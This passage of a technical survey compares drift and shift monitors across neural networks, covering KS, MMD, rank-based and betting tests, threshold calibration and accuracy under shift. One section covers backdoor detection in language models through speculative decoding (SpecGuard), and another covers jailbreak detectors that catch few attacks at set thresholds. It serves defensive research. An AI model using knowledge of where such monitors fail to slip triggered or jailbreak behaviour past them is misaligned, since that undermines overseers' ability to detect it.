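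With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the MMD monitor was tested on 30 null windows per network. It raised one false alarm on DeBERTa, one on Text-Moderation, none on ShieldGemma and three on Llama Guard. At the target rate, three or more alarms in 30 windows would occur by chance about 19% of the time, so this test is too small to show whether the method worked or failed on Llama Guard.

### Distances corrected for chance

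Another approach divides the distance by the distance an unrelated distribution would give. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, a Microsoft system that checks whether evaluation sets still resemble what users ask. Privacy rules prevent direct access to the conversations, so a language model inside the protected environment describes each one along 21 dimensions, such as the user's intent and the formality of the language, and only these descriptions leave the environment.

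For each dimension, let *P* be the distribution over categories in real traffic and *O* the distribution in the evaluation set. ProxyDrift measures the distance *d* between them as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then shuffles the shares in *O* among the categories 50,000 times and takes the average distance $\bar d_\pi$ from *P*. The alignment score is

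$$a = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{d}{\bar d_\pi}\right).$$

Identical distributions score 1. A score of 0 means that *O* is no closer to *P* than a random reshuffling of its shares would be.

A team replacing a network could apply the same correction to scores sorted into bins, although Levit and colleagues don't replace any network themselves. Suppose one network puts 90% of its reference scores in the upper of two bins, and a shift lowers this to 80%. The distance is 0.120 and the average after shuffling is 0.375, so the alignment score is 0.68. A second network splits its reference scores evenly between the bins, and a shift again moves ten percentage points from one bin to the other. Because both bins have the same reference share, shuffling doesn't change the distance, and the alignment score is 0.

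Setting bin edges at the quantiles of each network's own reference scores makes binned measures portable, but it also gives every bin the same reference share. A chance-corrected measure is then 0 for any shift, so a team that wants the chance correction has to use fixed bins, which have portability problems of their own.

The correction also doesn't account for sampling noise, because its baseline is a distribution unrelated to *P* rather than another sample of normal traffic. A small window can get a low alignment score without any shift, so the team still has to run null streams to set a threshold.

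### Mapping scores to reference ranks

The last common scale replaces each score *s* with its rank in the reference set,

$$u = F_{\text{ref}}(s),$$

which is the share of reference scores at or below *s*. The monitor then computes W1 on the ranks.

On network A, ranking against the reference logits turns the reference logits 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the shifted logits 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. W1 between the two ranked sets is 0.25. On network B, all the logits are twice as large but have the same ranks, so W1 is again 0.25. Without ranking, W1 was 1 on A and 2 on B. Applying a sigmoid before ranking would not change the ranked results, apart from rounding.

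With many continuous scores, the mapped distance has a simple meaning:

$$W_1^{\text{rank}} = \int_0^1 |u - G(F^{-1}(u))|\,du.$$

The rank version of W1 is the average vertical gap between the two cumulative curves, taken over the reference scores. It is therefore more sensitive than the KS statistic to a modest gap across the whole distribution and less sensitive to a large gap in one place, somewhat like the coverage-based detector for image classifiers.

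Ramdas and colleagues prove that mapping one sample through the other's cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives a distance with the same null distribution for all scores whose CDF is continuous and strictly increasing. They compare the mapped scores with the uniform distribution on 0 to 1 rather than with the mapped reference scores, but this choice makes little difference when the reference set is large. They give the large-sample result for W2 and the largest difference between quantiles, and the result for W1 follows from the same lemma. With two samples of 100 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the critical value for W1 is about 0.08 on any network that meets the CDF conditions.

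The rank version doesn't measure how far scores move outside the reference range. Suppose the shifted input with a logit of 0 on network A had a logit of −20 instead. The raw W1 would rise from 1 to 6, but the rank version would stay at 0.25, because both logits lie below every reference score and so have rank 0. This matters most on confident networks. If all of a network's reference scores lie between 0.990 and 0.999, the rank version gives the same distance whether every score in a window falls to 0.985 or to 0.01.

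Tied scores violate the continuity condition. If 90% of reference scores equal 1, a normal input usually gets rank 1, so the ranks are far from evenly spread. Giving each tied score a random rank within the tied group restores the null distribution but adds noise.

Embeddings have no natural order, so they need a different kind of rank. *Multivariate Distribution-Free Nonparametric Testing* (2025) describes tests that use ranks from optimal transport, where vectors are matched to a fixed set of points as closely as possible overall. A standard test applied to the matched points has a null distribution that doesn't depend on the distribution of the original vectors. In principle, this would solve the threshold problem for embeddings. But with a few hundred inputs and thousands of coordinates, the matching may be so noisy that the test has little power.

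### From p-values to a running bet

The methods so far judge a window at a time. A conformal p-value applies the same logic to a single input, by asking how unusual its score is among the reference scores. Leong uses a two-sided version. With *n* reference scores $r_i$ and a new score *s*,

$$p = 2\min\left(\frac{1+\#\{i:r_i\ge s\}}{n+1},\ \frac{1+\#\{i:r_i\le s\}}{n+1}\right).$$

If the new input is exchangeable with the reference inputs, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5% for any network and any score distribution. With 500 reference scores, the smallest possible p-value is 2/501, or about 0.004.

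A test martingale combines these p-values over time. Its value is the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at fair odds that the traffic has shifted. If there is no shift, the gambler's expected wealth never grows, and by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*. A monitor that raises an alarm at a wealth of 20 would therefore have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over a stream of any length.

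Leong's scan martingale multiplies the wealth by $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$ after each input, with *κ* = 0.3. The bet is fair because this factor averages 1 when *p* is evenly spread between 0 and 1. P-values below about 0.18 raise the wealth, and larger ones lower it.

On normal traffic, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.5 per input on average. After 100 normal inputs, the wealth is typically around 10⁻²², and if a shift started then, the wealth would first have to recover from that loss. The scan martingale therefore starts a new bet at every input and keeps the latest 50 running. Because any of the 50 could raise a false alarm, each must reach a wealth of 50/0.05 = 1,000 instead of 20. The table shows how many consecutive inputs with the same p-value this takes.

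| p-value of each input | Wealth multiplied by | Inputs to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 14.3 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 2.44 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 1.50 | 17 |
| 0.20 | 0.93 | never |

The last row shows that the scan martingale can miss a large shift. Suppose every shifted prompt scores at the 90th percentile of the reference scores. The KS statistic between shifted and normal traffic is then about 0.9, which a KS monitor would detect quickly. But 10% of normal prompts score at least as high, so each shifted prompt has a p-value of about 0.2, and the scan martingale never raises an alarm.

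### Equal false alarms, unequal detection

The scan martingale used the same two settings on all four of Leong's classifiers and raised false alarms on 0.0–1.0% of null streams. The KS monitor raised false alarms on 2.0–9.5% of its control streams, even though each network had its own threshold. These rates aren't directly comparable because Leong drew the scan martingale's null streams from the same 500 scores that formed its reference set, while the KS monitor's control streams used separate prompts.

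The scan martingale detected 100% of shifts on the encoders but 57–77% on the decoders. The decoder figures match a test in which shifted prompts rose to 30% of the traffic over 50 inputs. The next table compares the detection rates of the scan martingale and the KS monitor on the two decoders at three levels of mixing.

| Share of prompts shifted | Llama Guard, scan | Llama Guard, KS | ShieldGemma, scan | ShieldGemma, KS |
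|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 73% | 7% | 67% |
| 20% | 13% | 97% | 30% | 100% |
| 30% | 57% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

The betting rule explains much of this. Each bet runs for at most 50 inputs, so for its wealth to reach 1,000, the logarithm of that wealth must grow by an average of at least 0.138 per input. If 15% of prompts are shifted, the logarithm falls on average, even when every shifted prompt scores beyond the whole reference set, because the normal prompts lower it more than the shifted ones raise it. An alarm then requires several shifted prompts to arrive close together by chance. If 30% are shifted, the average growth is 0.45 per input, well above the required rate.

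But the decoders give harmless prompts a wide range of scores, so a shifted prompt's score is less likely to lie beyond all of them. If each shifted prompt has a p-value of 0.02 instead of 0.004, the growth at 30% drops to 0.11, and the monitor will raise no alarm on many streams.

Leong suggests a higher *κ* for decoders. At *κ* = 0.7, the gambler would lose much less on normal prompts, and a mixture with 15% extreme scores would produce growth of about 0.147 per input, just enough for an alarm. However, a sudden, complete shift with extreme scores would take six inputs to detect instead of three. With shared settings, a team therefore doesn't have to tune the false-alarm rate for each network, but it may still have to tune for detection power.

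### What is proved and what is only measured

Ville's inequality and the guarantee for a single conformal p-value are both theorems, but combining them requires each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones. Leong doesn't prove this for a frozen reference set. If the 500 reference scores include too few high ones, every high score that follows gets too small a p-value, and the errors accumulate instead of cancelling out.

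The error that the proof can't exclude could not have affected the low measured rates, because the null streams came from the reference scores themselves and the reference set therefore represented the traffic perfectly. Leong did measure the effect of an imperfect reference in a simulation of a related betting test, which compares the average score with its normal value. Across the four networks, false alarms occurred in 0.0–0.8% of streams when the test used the true average, 1.0–4.5% when it used an estimate from 500 scores, and 0.2–2.2% when it used an estimate from 2,000 scores.

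Even if the p-values were valid given the past, the threshold of 1,000 would limit false alarms only over 50 inputs, since a longer stream contains more than 50 bets. Leong mentions two repairs. A team could calibrate the threshold on null streams of the same length as the deployment, but the martingale was supposed to avoid that work. Or it could give each bet its own share of the permitted 5%, shrinking the shares over time so that their total never exceeds 5%. The threshold then rises over time, and later shifts take longer to detect.

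A full proof is available if the monitor ranks each score among all earlier scores, rather than only a frozen set, and breaks ties at random. The p-values are then independent as long as the inputs are exchangeable, so Ville's inequality applies on any network. The drawback is that shifted scores join the comparison set, so they eventually stop looking unusual.

### Thresholds that adapt during operation

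Some monitors adjust the threshold as they run, which might seem to solve the problem of a new network automatically. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, do this by testing after each alarm whether it came at the right time. They run three versions of the network side by side on the next few batches of data:

- If a version retrained on the batch before the alarm is the most accurate, the alarm came too late, and the threshold drops to that earlier batch's value.
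- If a version retrained on the batch that raised the alarm is best, the threshold stays where it is.
- If the unchanged network is best, the alarm was unnecessary, and the threshold rises to just above the value that triggered it.

On a dataset of airline flights, this reduced the number of alarms from 36 to 3 and raised average accuracy from 48.64% to 58.31%. Lu and colleagues also prove that the best changing threshold is at least as good as the best fixed one, which is true by definition because a fixed threshold is a changing threshold that never changes. The theorem doesn't show that their algorithm finds the best changing threshold.

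The method needs labels to compare accuracy, so teams that monitor scores for lack of labels can't use it. It also targets the accuracy of a repeatedly retrained network rather than a stated false-alarm rate. If a shift proves harmless, the method raises the threshold, so a later harmful shift of the same size may not trigger an alarm.

Without labels, a monitor can adapt only by treating recent traffic as normal. Leong recommends a reference set that moves forward with time for long deployments, where harmless traffic also changes, but didn't test it. The monitor could miss a slow shift because the reference set would shift too. Suppose an extra 1% of traffic changes each day, and the network separates changed inputs perfectly from normal ones. Against a fixed reference set, the expected KS statistic passes 0.192 after about 20 days. Against traffic from ten days earlier, it never exceeds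 0.10, even after 90% of the traffic has changed.

Replacing the network can also hide a shift. If a shift is already under way and the team builds the new reference set from last week's traffic, the monitor will treat the shifted inputs as normal. The team can avoid this by scoring the old reference inputs with the new network. It can also score last week's traffic with the new network and compare the two sets before the monitor goes live. For long deployments, it makes sense to run a frozen monitor alongside the adaptive one and update the frozen reference only after someone has looked at the recent inputs.

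### When the new scores barely respond to the shift

Recalibration can't restore detection power if the new network gives shifted inputs nearly the same scores as normal ones. Leong calibrated a threshold for each of the four classifiers, but the monitor still needed an average of 94 inputs to raise an alarm for prompts in Singlish (a form of English spoken in Singapore) on Llama Guard, compared with 32 on DeBERTa. Leong suggests, but did not test, that Llama Guard's scores hardly respond to such surface changes, so the window needs many shifted prompts before its score distribution looks different.

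Lowering the threshold would speed up detection but cause more false alarms. If the network responds only weakly to a shift, more data can help. Suppose a complete shift produces a KS statistic of only 0.1. With 100 inputs each in the window and the reference set, the statistic is well below the critical value of 0.192. Each would need about 370 inputs to bring the critical value down to 0.1. If the shift leaves the scores unchanged, no window is large enough to detect it.

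The team could then try the embedding, or keep running the old network on a copy of the traffic only to detect shift. The old threshold is still valid for the old network, but an alarm from that network is not evidence that the new one has become less accurate.

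## How should monitors be compared across networks?

To compare monitors fairly, researchers should set them all to the same false-alarm rate over streams of the same length, using the same reference inputs, and then measure how many shifts each one detects and how quickly. AUROC can't replace these measurements because it isn't calculated at a specific threshold. To learn whether architecture matters, researchers also need to train several networks of each architecture, since networks with the same architecture can differ between training runs.

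### A high AUROC can hide a failed threshold

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) monitors language models for backdoors that are activated by a trigger in the prompt. It uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. The score is the share of drafted tokens that the large model accepts. It usually falls when a trigger makes the large model behave in a way the small model doesn't predict.

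On normal prompts, the average score ranged from about 0.68 for summarisation to 0.83 for maths problems. AUROC was 0.979 for chat, 1.000 for maths, 0.965 for code and 0.874 for summarisation, so the score still separated triggered prompts from normal ones. But a threshold of 0.75, which might suit maths, would probably flag more than half of normal summarisation requests. These differences came from changing the traffic on a single network, but changing the network can shift the baseline in the same way.

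Triggered prompts scored far below normal ones on average in all four kinds of text, so a single low threshold might have worked for all of them. But a team would need examples of triggered prompts to know that. A team with only normal traffic has to set the threshold near the edge of the normal scores, and that edge varies with the kind of text.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors on four chat models. Jailbreaks are prompts that try to make a chat model answer requests it would normally refuse, and these detectors judge one prompt at a time. For one detector and one family of attacks, AUROC was 0.942 on Llama-2, 0.918 on Llama-3 and 0.981 on Mistral. But with thresholds set to flag about 5% of normal prompts, the detector caught 11% of the attacks on Llama-2, 0.2% on Llama-3 and 100% on Mistral.

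A monitor can easily have a high AUROC but detect few attacks at a given threshold. If every attack scores at the 92nd percentile of normal prompts, AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold at the 95th percentile detects none of them. The Llama-2 results are consistent with this, because letting the false-positive rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection from 11% to 100%.

AUROC is more useful for choosing between detectors on one network. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for agents trained by reinforcement learning, the detector with the best AUROC also had the fewest false positives at 95% detection for eight of nine anomalies. *ArtifactBench* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated music, reports AUROC separately from results at a threshold. It sets the threshold on calibration data, allowing at most 5% false positives, and then keeps it fixed.

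### Matching false-alarm rates

Default settings are a poor basis for comparing monitors. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, MMD raised very few false alarms but detected almost nothing, while the KS test detected drift on up to 90% of the days that had it. MMD may be insensitive to those shifts, or its default threshold may be too strict. Only a comparison at equal false-alarm rates can distinguish these explanations.

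In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) ran detectors at their default settings and then at settings chosen to give no false alarms on null streams, with separate streams for calibration and testing. Most of these detectors track a network's errors, so they need labels. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting Oda tried. Page–Hinkley avoided false alarms only at a threshold that missed every shift of one type. A fair comparison should report such failures instead of leaving the detectors out.

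Zero observed false alarms is a weak target, because a detector that raises false alarms on 5% of null streams has a 60% chance of raising none on ten of them. A better target is a rate above zero, such as 5%, checked on many fresh streams.

Monitors set to the same target false-alarm rate can still miss that target. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) allowed each monitor false alarms on 30% of streams and calibrated all of them on the same normal data. One monitor, which tracks the share of low-confidence inputs, raised an alarm on all 90 null streams, though these were variants of one shared stream, so the result is closer to one failure than to 90. The share of low-confidence inputs had risen from 6.1% during calibration to 7.3% in the later normal traffic. Researchers should therefore compare monitors at their measured false-alarm rates, not their target rates.

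The length of the null streams used to set thresholds can also affect the comparison. Leong compared the scan martingale with the KS monitor on DeBERTa, using 30 streams of 800 prompts in which rephrased harmful prompts gradually rose to 20% of the traffic. The martingale detected the shift in 93% of streams. The KS monitor detected it in 87% when its threshold came from null streams of 500 prompts, but in 73% when the null streams had 800. Using the longer null streams therefore increased the martingale's lead from 6 to 20 percentage points.

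Latency depends on the testing schedule. Leong's MMD monitor detected all 120 shifted streams, across every network and shift, after exactly 100 inputs. The test program only examined full windows of 100 shifted inputs, so 100 was the lowest latency it could record. The KS monitor could raise an alarm while its window held both normal and shifted inputs, so the two monitors' latencies aren't comparable.

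### Equal reference data

Leong also compared the KS monitor with the betting test that tracks the average score. In the first comparison, the KS monitor used 100 reference scores from the start of each stream, while the betting test used the average of 500.

The betting test's apparent advantage in detecting weak shifts disappeared when Leong gave the KS monitor the same 500 reference scores and recalibrated its threshold. Before these changes, when rephrased prompts rose to 30% of DeBERTa's traffic, the betting test detected the shift in 10 of 10 streams and the KS monitor in only 4. Afterward, the KS monitor detected the shift in all 10, after an average of 71.5 inputs compared with 122.6 for the betting test.

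Leong repeated the comparison with sudden, complete shifts on all four classifiers, using three kinds of shift and ten streams of each. With equal reference data, the KS monitor took an average of 27.5 inputs to detect a shift, and the betting test took 35.7. The KS monitor was faster in 8 of the 12 combinations of classifier and shift. Leong withdrew the earlier claim that the betting test was better at low levels of mixing. The new comparison doesn't prove that the KS monitor is better, though, because Leong didn't calibrate either monitor's false-alarm rate on streams independent of the reference data.

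A difference in reference set size can easily be mistaken for a difference between networks. Suppose a team has collected 10,000 reference scores from its old network but only 100 from the new one. With windows of 100 and a 5% false-alarm rate for a single test, the KS threshold is 0.136 for the old network and 0.192 for the new one. If a complete shift produces a KS statistic of 0.5 on both networks, the monitor needs about 27 inputs to detect it on the old network and 38 on the new one. The monitor appears 40% slower on the new network only because the reference set is smaller.

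Using equal amounts of reference data may still not make a comparison fair. On Mistral, Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and changed only which examples a detector used as its reference. Detection of one attack family ranged from 0 to 100%. On each chat model, the reference sets that came with the detector's published code ranked first or second by average AUROC among about 50 random draws, so a single published result may be unusually good. A comparison should therefore repeat the whole procedure with several reference sets and give every network the same inputs each time.

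### Early alarms and missing runs

An alarm before the shift begins is a false alarm, even if a real shift follows. If researchers drop such runs, the comparison favors monitors with low thresholds, because their false alarms disappear from the results and their remaining alarms come quickly.

The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 of Leong's runs, but in 68 it did so before the shift. In 45 runs, it raised an alarm on the paired stream that had no shift, and 7 runs had both problems. Leong counted these 106 runs as failures when calculating the detection rate of 86.8%, but had to leave them out of the average latencies.

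Leong excluded 23.8% of runs with adversarial suffixes (strings of text optimised to fool a classifier), compared with 6.9–15.0% for the other shifts. Excluding runs also affects the conclusions. Leong calculated how much of the variance in latency came from some classifiers being slower than others on particular shifts. This interaction accounted for 18.6% of the variance when Leong left the failed runs out, but 2–3% when Leong assigned them long latencies instead.

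Researchers can keep every run in the comparison by reporting the share of streams in which the monitor first raises an alarm within, say, 50, 100 or 200 inputs after the shift. An alarm before the shift counts as a failure at all three cutoffs. A run should stay in the total even if the network crashes or returns an invalid score, as in *ArtifactBench*, which reports such failures separately and compares networks on the inputs that both scored successfully.

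### Detection curves

Testing at only one shift size can hide a difference between networks, because all monitors miss a tiny shift and detect a huge one. A detection curve instead plots the detection rate against shift size. It starts at the false-alarm rate, where there is no shift, and usually rises towards 100%.

Suppose completely shifted traffic gives a KS statistic of 0.8 on one network and 0.4 on another. If a share *p* of the window has shifted, the expected statistics are about 0.8*p* and 0.4*p*. With the same threshold, the second network needs about twice the share of shifted inputs to reach the same detection rate. When detection rate is plotted against the shifted share on a logarithmic axis, the second network's curve has roughly the same shape as the first's but lies further to the right.

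In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) measured detection curves for four simulated robots. Each robot had a world model, a network that predicts the robot's next sensor readings. The monitors tracked the prediction error. Hong added an error to the velocity readings that grew steadily at one of 16 rates, and ran 80 episodes for each combination of robot, monitor and rate.

The curves were steep and S-shaped for all three types of detector, but their position varied. On a robot called Ant, the rise came at drift rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, depending on the detector's settings. On Hopper, it came between 0.007 and 0.012. For three of the four robots, a formula based on the settings explained 89–97% of the variation in position, but a single formula for all four explained only 45%. The position of the curve on one system therefore does not reliably predict its position on another.

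False alarms can also move a curve. On a third robot, Walker2d, detectors fired in 12–44% of episodes at the lowest drift rate. Hong corrected for this with

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r-f}{1-f},$$

where *r* is the measured detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. A detector with 72% detection and 44% false alarms gets a corrected rate of 50%, as does one with 56% detection and 12% false alarms. After this correction, the curves for different settings rose at about the same drift rate, 0.002. Much of the apparent difference between settings had come from false alarms.

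The correction assumes that false alarms and real detections occur independently, so matching the false-alarm rates first is safer. Researchers should also measure those rates without drift. Hong used the lowest drift rate, 0.0001, but on Ant the most sensitive settings may already detect real drift at that level.

Hong also tested world models with widths of 128, 512 and 1,024 units per hidden layer. On one robot, the prediction error fell from 0.254 to 0.145, but the detection curves hardly changed on any robot. The detector in this test divides by the normal variation in the error, so a change in scale has no effect if the normal variation and the response to drift shrink by the same factor. All three networks had the same basic design. With a different architecture, these two quantities could change by different factors, which would change the curve.

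To compare curves, researchers need a common scale for shift size. Hong found that no detector detected an error that rose and fell regularly, and concluded that the prediction errors contain no information about such drift. But at a setting of 0.5, the steadily growing error reaches 350 by the end of an episode, while the one that rises and falls never exceeds 0.5, so some of the difference in detection may be due to size. When comparing networks, the scale should describe the inputs, such as the share of shifted inputs or the strength of the noise, because each network changes the scores differently.

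### Separating architecture from training

An experiment to compare monitors across networks could use four architectures of similar size, with five networks of each. All 20 networks would be trained on the same data, and networks with the same architecture would differ only in their random seed. Researchers would run the same null and shifted streams on every network, with several kinds of shift at five or more sizes each.

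The seeds are essential because networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in other ways. Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which a proof shows that small changes can't alter the network's prediction. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that certified robustness varied with a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds. The paper cites a standard deviation of only 0.1% for the accuracy of ResNet50 networks across 50 seeds. A monitor's behaviour might vary as much across seeds as certified robustness does, and the false alarms on three copies of Qwen3-0.6B that differed only in seed suggest it can vary enough to matter.

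A variance analysis can separate these influences. Let *y* be the result, such as latency, on stream *r* with shift *s*, for the network with architecture *a* and seed *k*:

$$y_{aksr}=\mu+A_a+N_{ak}+S_s+(AS)_{as}+(NS)_{aks}+\varepsilon_{aksr}.$$

- $\mu$ is the overall average.
- $A_a$ is the average effect of the architecture.
- $N_{ak}$ is the difference between one network and the average for its architecture.
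- $S_s$ is the average difficulty of the shift.
- $(AS)_{as}$ is large if some architectures find particular shifts harder than others do.
- $(NS)_{aks}$ is the same for networks that differ only in their seed.
- $\varepsilon_{aksr}$ is the noise from one stream to the next.

An architecture effect is convincing only if it is large compared with the differences between training seeds, and the interaction of architecture and shift has to exceed the interaction of seed and shift. Neither comparison is possible with only one network per architecture. Leong used 20 seeds per condition, but the seeds changed the streams rather than the networks, so the results describe four particular classifiers.

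Running a monitor on more streams can't make up for testing it on too few networks. Suppose latency has a standard deviation of 8 inputs between seeds and 20 between streams. If researchers run 500 streams on a single network, the standard error of the architecture's average is $\sqrt{8^2+20^2/500}=8.0$ inputs. If they divide the 500 streams among five networks, it is $\sqrt{8^2/5+20^2/500}=3.7$. With five networks per architecture, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 inputs between two architectures. Detecting a difference of 10 inputs with the same probability requires about 12 networks per architecture.

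To test whether thresholds carry over, researchers could use the same 20 networks, setting a threshold on each one and trying it on the other 19. Of the 380 resulting combinations, 80 pair networks with the same architecture and 300 pair networks with different ones. If false-alarm rates change as much within architectures as between them, the difference in architecture isn't what makes thresholds fail.

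### How many null streams are enough?

False alarms are rare, so measuring them takes a lot of normal traffic. Suppose the true false-alarm rates on two networks are 2% and 5% per stream. With 50 null streams each, the expected numbers of false alarms are 1 and 2.5, which chance could easily reverse. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a significance level of 5%, the number of streams per network is

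$$n\approx\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1=0.02$, $p_2=0.05$ and $\bar p=0.035$ is their average. The result is about 590. With 200 streams per network, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 37%.

If both networks score the same streams, the number depends on how often their false alarms coincide:

| Comparison, with an 80% chance of success | Null streams |
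|---|---|
| Show that one network with a true rate of 2% is below 5% (one-sided test, at most 6 alarms) | 235 |
| Compare 2% with 5%, separate streams for each network | 590 per network |
| Compare 2% with 5%, same streams, unrelated false alarms | 590 shared |
| Compare 2% with 5%, same streams, every alarm on the 2% network also occurs on the other | 260 shared |

At 500 prompts per stream, 590 streams require 295,000 normal prompts, which all 20 networks can share. The streams must also be independent, unlike Leong's 200 control runs per classifier, which all drew on the same 500 prompts.

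Even with 590 streams, a comparison covers only two particular thresholds, and thresholds set from 50 null streams vary widely by chance. Researchers should therefore repeat the calibration several times with new null streams and compare the average rates.

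## Does an alarm mean the same loss of accuracy on every network?

An alarm can come with a large loss of accuracy on one network and none on another, even when both monitors show the same distance. The distance measures how much the scores have changed, not whether the network's decisions are still right. Some methods instead estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs, but each relies on an assumption that the shift may break.

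### Where distance and accuracy separate

Suppose a network decides whether X-rays show pneumonia, gives its answer a probability of 0.95 every time, and is right 95% of the time. A new machine then produces slightly greyer images. The network's answers stay the same, but it now gives each one a probability of 0.80. The KS statistic is 1, but accuracy is still 95%.

Accuracy can also drop without an alarm. Suppose a new strain of the disease leaves marks that the network mistakes for old scars, so it calls these patients healthy, again with a probability of 0.95. If they make up 20% of the traffic, accuracy drops to 76%, but the KS statistic on the top probability is 0.

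Two networks can also show the same moderate distance but lose different amounts of accuracy. Say the scores of 30% of inputs fall from 0.95 to 0.60 on both networks, which gives a KS statistic of 0.30. If one network still classifies all those inputs correctly and the other now gets half of them wrong, the first loses no accuracy and the second loses 15 points.

### Only the inputs a network gets wrong matter

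A lemma by Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, shows why the same shift can hurt one network and help another. Let *r* be the number of times more common an input, together with its true label, is in the new data than in the old. Let *ℓ* be 1 where the network is wrong and 0 where it is right. The loss of accuracy is then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(r-1)\,\ell\,\big].$$

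The lemma follows because the error rate on the old data is the average of *ℓ*, and the error rate on the new data is the average of *rℓ*, both taken over the old data. It assumes that the network stays fixed, that both distributions have densities with respect to a common measure, and that every combination of input and label in the new data could also have occurred in the old. A new class violates the last assumption.

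Suppose normal traffic is 80% daytime photographs, 10% night photographs and 10% foggy photographs. Network D gets every night photograph wrong, network E gets every foggy one wrong, and both get everything else right, so each is 90% accurate. If the share of night photographs then doubles and the foggy ones disappear, network D loses 0.1 × (2 − 1), or 10 points of accuracy, while network E's loss is 0.1 × (0 − 1), which is a gain of 10 points.

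If each network gives low scores to exactly the photographs it gets wrong, the KS statistic is 0.1 on both. The share of low scores rises on D and falls on E, but the KS statistic does not show the direction of the change.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the lemma that no monitor that uses only features can be perfectly calibrated to harm. The lemma is an identity about accuracy and doesn't involve monitors, so the conclusion needs one more step. If two deployments have identical inputs but different true labels, a monitor without labels receives the same data in both and must give the same output, although the network's accuracy differs. The argument doesn't settle how well a monitor could do if the relation between inputs and labels stayed fixed and the team knew where its network tends to err.

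A small KS statistic doesn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy. The total variation distance between the old and new data is the largest change in the probability of any event. A wrong prediction is an event, so the loss of accuracy can't exceed that distance. (Nguyen and colleagues prove a bound twice as large.) The KS statistic can't exceed the total variation distance either, but the KS statistic and the loss of accuracy don't limit each other.

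### A century of school portraits

On one set of aerial photographs, three networks with different architectures lost between about 7 and 14 points of accuracy. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which networks learned to classify portraits of American high-school seniors as male or female. The 37,921 portraits were taken between 1905 and 2013, and hairstyles, clothing and image quality changed over that period. Each network was trained on all portraits up to a cutoff year and then tested on portraits from every later year.

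The study covered 21 image models, with five random seeds each. Twelve were trained from scratch, in three sizes of each of four types: multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, which have no built-in assumptions about image structure), plain convolutional networks (CNNs), ResNets and vision transformers (ViTs). The other nine were frozen pretrained networks with a new final layer.

Averaged over all cutoffs, the loss of accuracy on later years ranged from 7.1 points for the smallest MLP to 13.9 points for a CNN and a ResNet. The next table gives the average loss for each family, where negative numbers are gains.

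| Family | All cutoffs | Trained up to 1944 | Trained up to 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 13.3 | 16.7 | −5.3 |
| ResNet | 13.1 | 16.2 | −1.4 |
| MLP | 10.7 | 12.4 | −4.8 |
| ViT | 9.2 | 20.3 | −5.9 |
| Frozen pretrained | 9.1 | 21.4 | −4.4 |

The ranking of families by accuracy lost depends on the cutoff year. CNNs and ResNets lost the most overall, but with a cutoff of 1944 the ViTs and pretrained networks lost more. With a cutoff of 1978, every family did better on later portraits than on those from 1978. The overall averages are also hard to interpret, because early cutoffs have more later years to test and therefore get more weight in the average for later years than in the average for cutoff years.

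Holzinger and Colletti argue that CNNs and ResNets learn sharp local details that soon go out of date. But a weak network's accuracy also has less room to fall, since guessing gives about 50%. The largest CNN fell from 92.7% to 79.0%, losing 32% of its margin over guessing. DINOv3-S, a frozen pretrained network, fell from 65.8% to 57.9% and lost half its margin, so the CNN was more robust by this measure.

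The ranking by accuracy on later portraits was more consistent across cutoff years. CNNs and ResNets took the top six places with cutoffs of 1944 and 2012, and the top four with a cutoff of 1978. A team could therefore predict which network would be most accurate on future portraits more reliably than how much accuracy each would lose.

A network's size mattered almost as much as its architecture family. The accuracy loss at an alarm ranged from 7.1 to 12.7 points on the three MLPs, nearly the full range across all 21 models. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they didn't match the families for size and ran no significance tests.

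The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. DeBERTa-v3, a frozen encoder, had the smallest rise in error of any text model tested on product reviews. On abstracts of scientific papers, it lost 6.5 points of AUROC, while the families trained for the task lost 2.7 to 3.4. A network that resists one shift may be unusually sensitive to another, so a team can't use a fixed ratio for each architecture to convert distance into lost accuracy.

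### A small distance and a large error

Holzinger and Colletti measured accuracy but no distances. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) measured both for two pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, without training them further. They created three shifts in each of three road-traffic datasets: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from one group of sensors to another. They computed W1, the KS statistic and the difference in means on the raw readings, so each shift had the same distances for both forecasters.

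In seven of the nine cases, both forecasters did better after the shift. The results from one dataset, LargeST-SD, show how little the distance revealed:

| Shift | W1 (vehicles per 15 minutes) | Change in error, Chronos-2 | Change in error, TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays to weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| To other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |
| Peak to off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |

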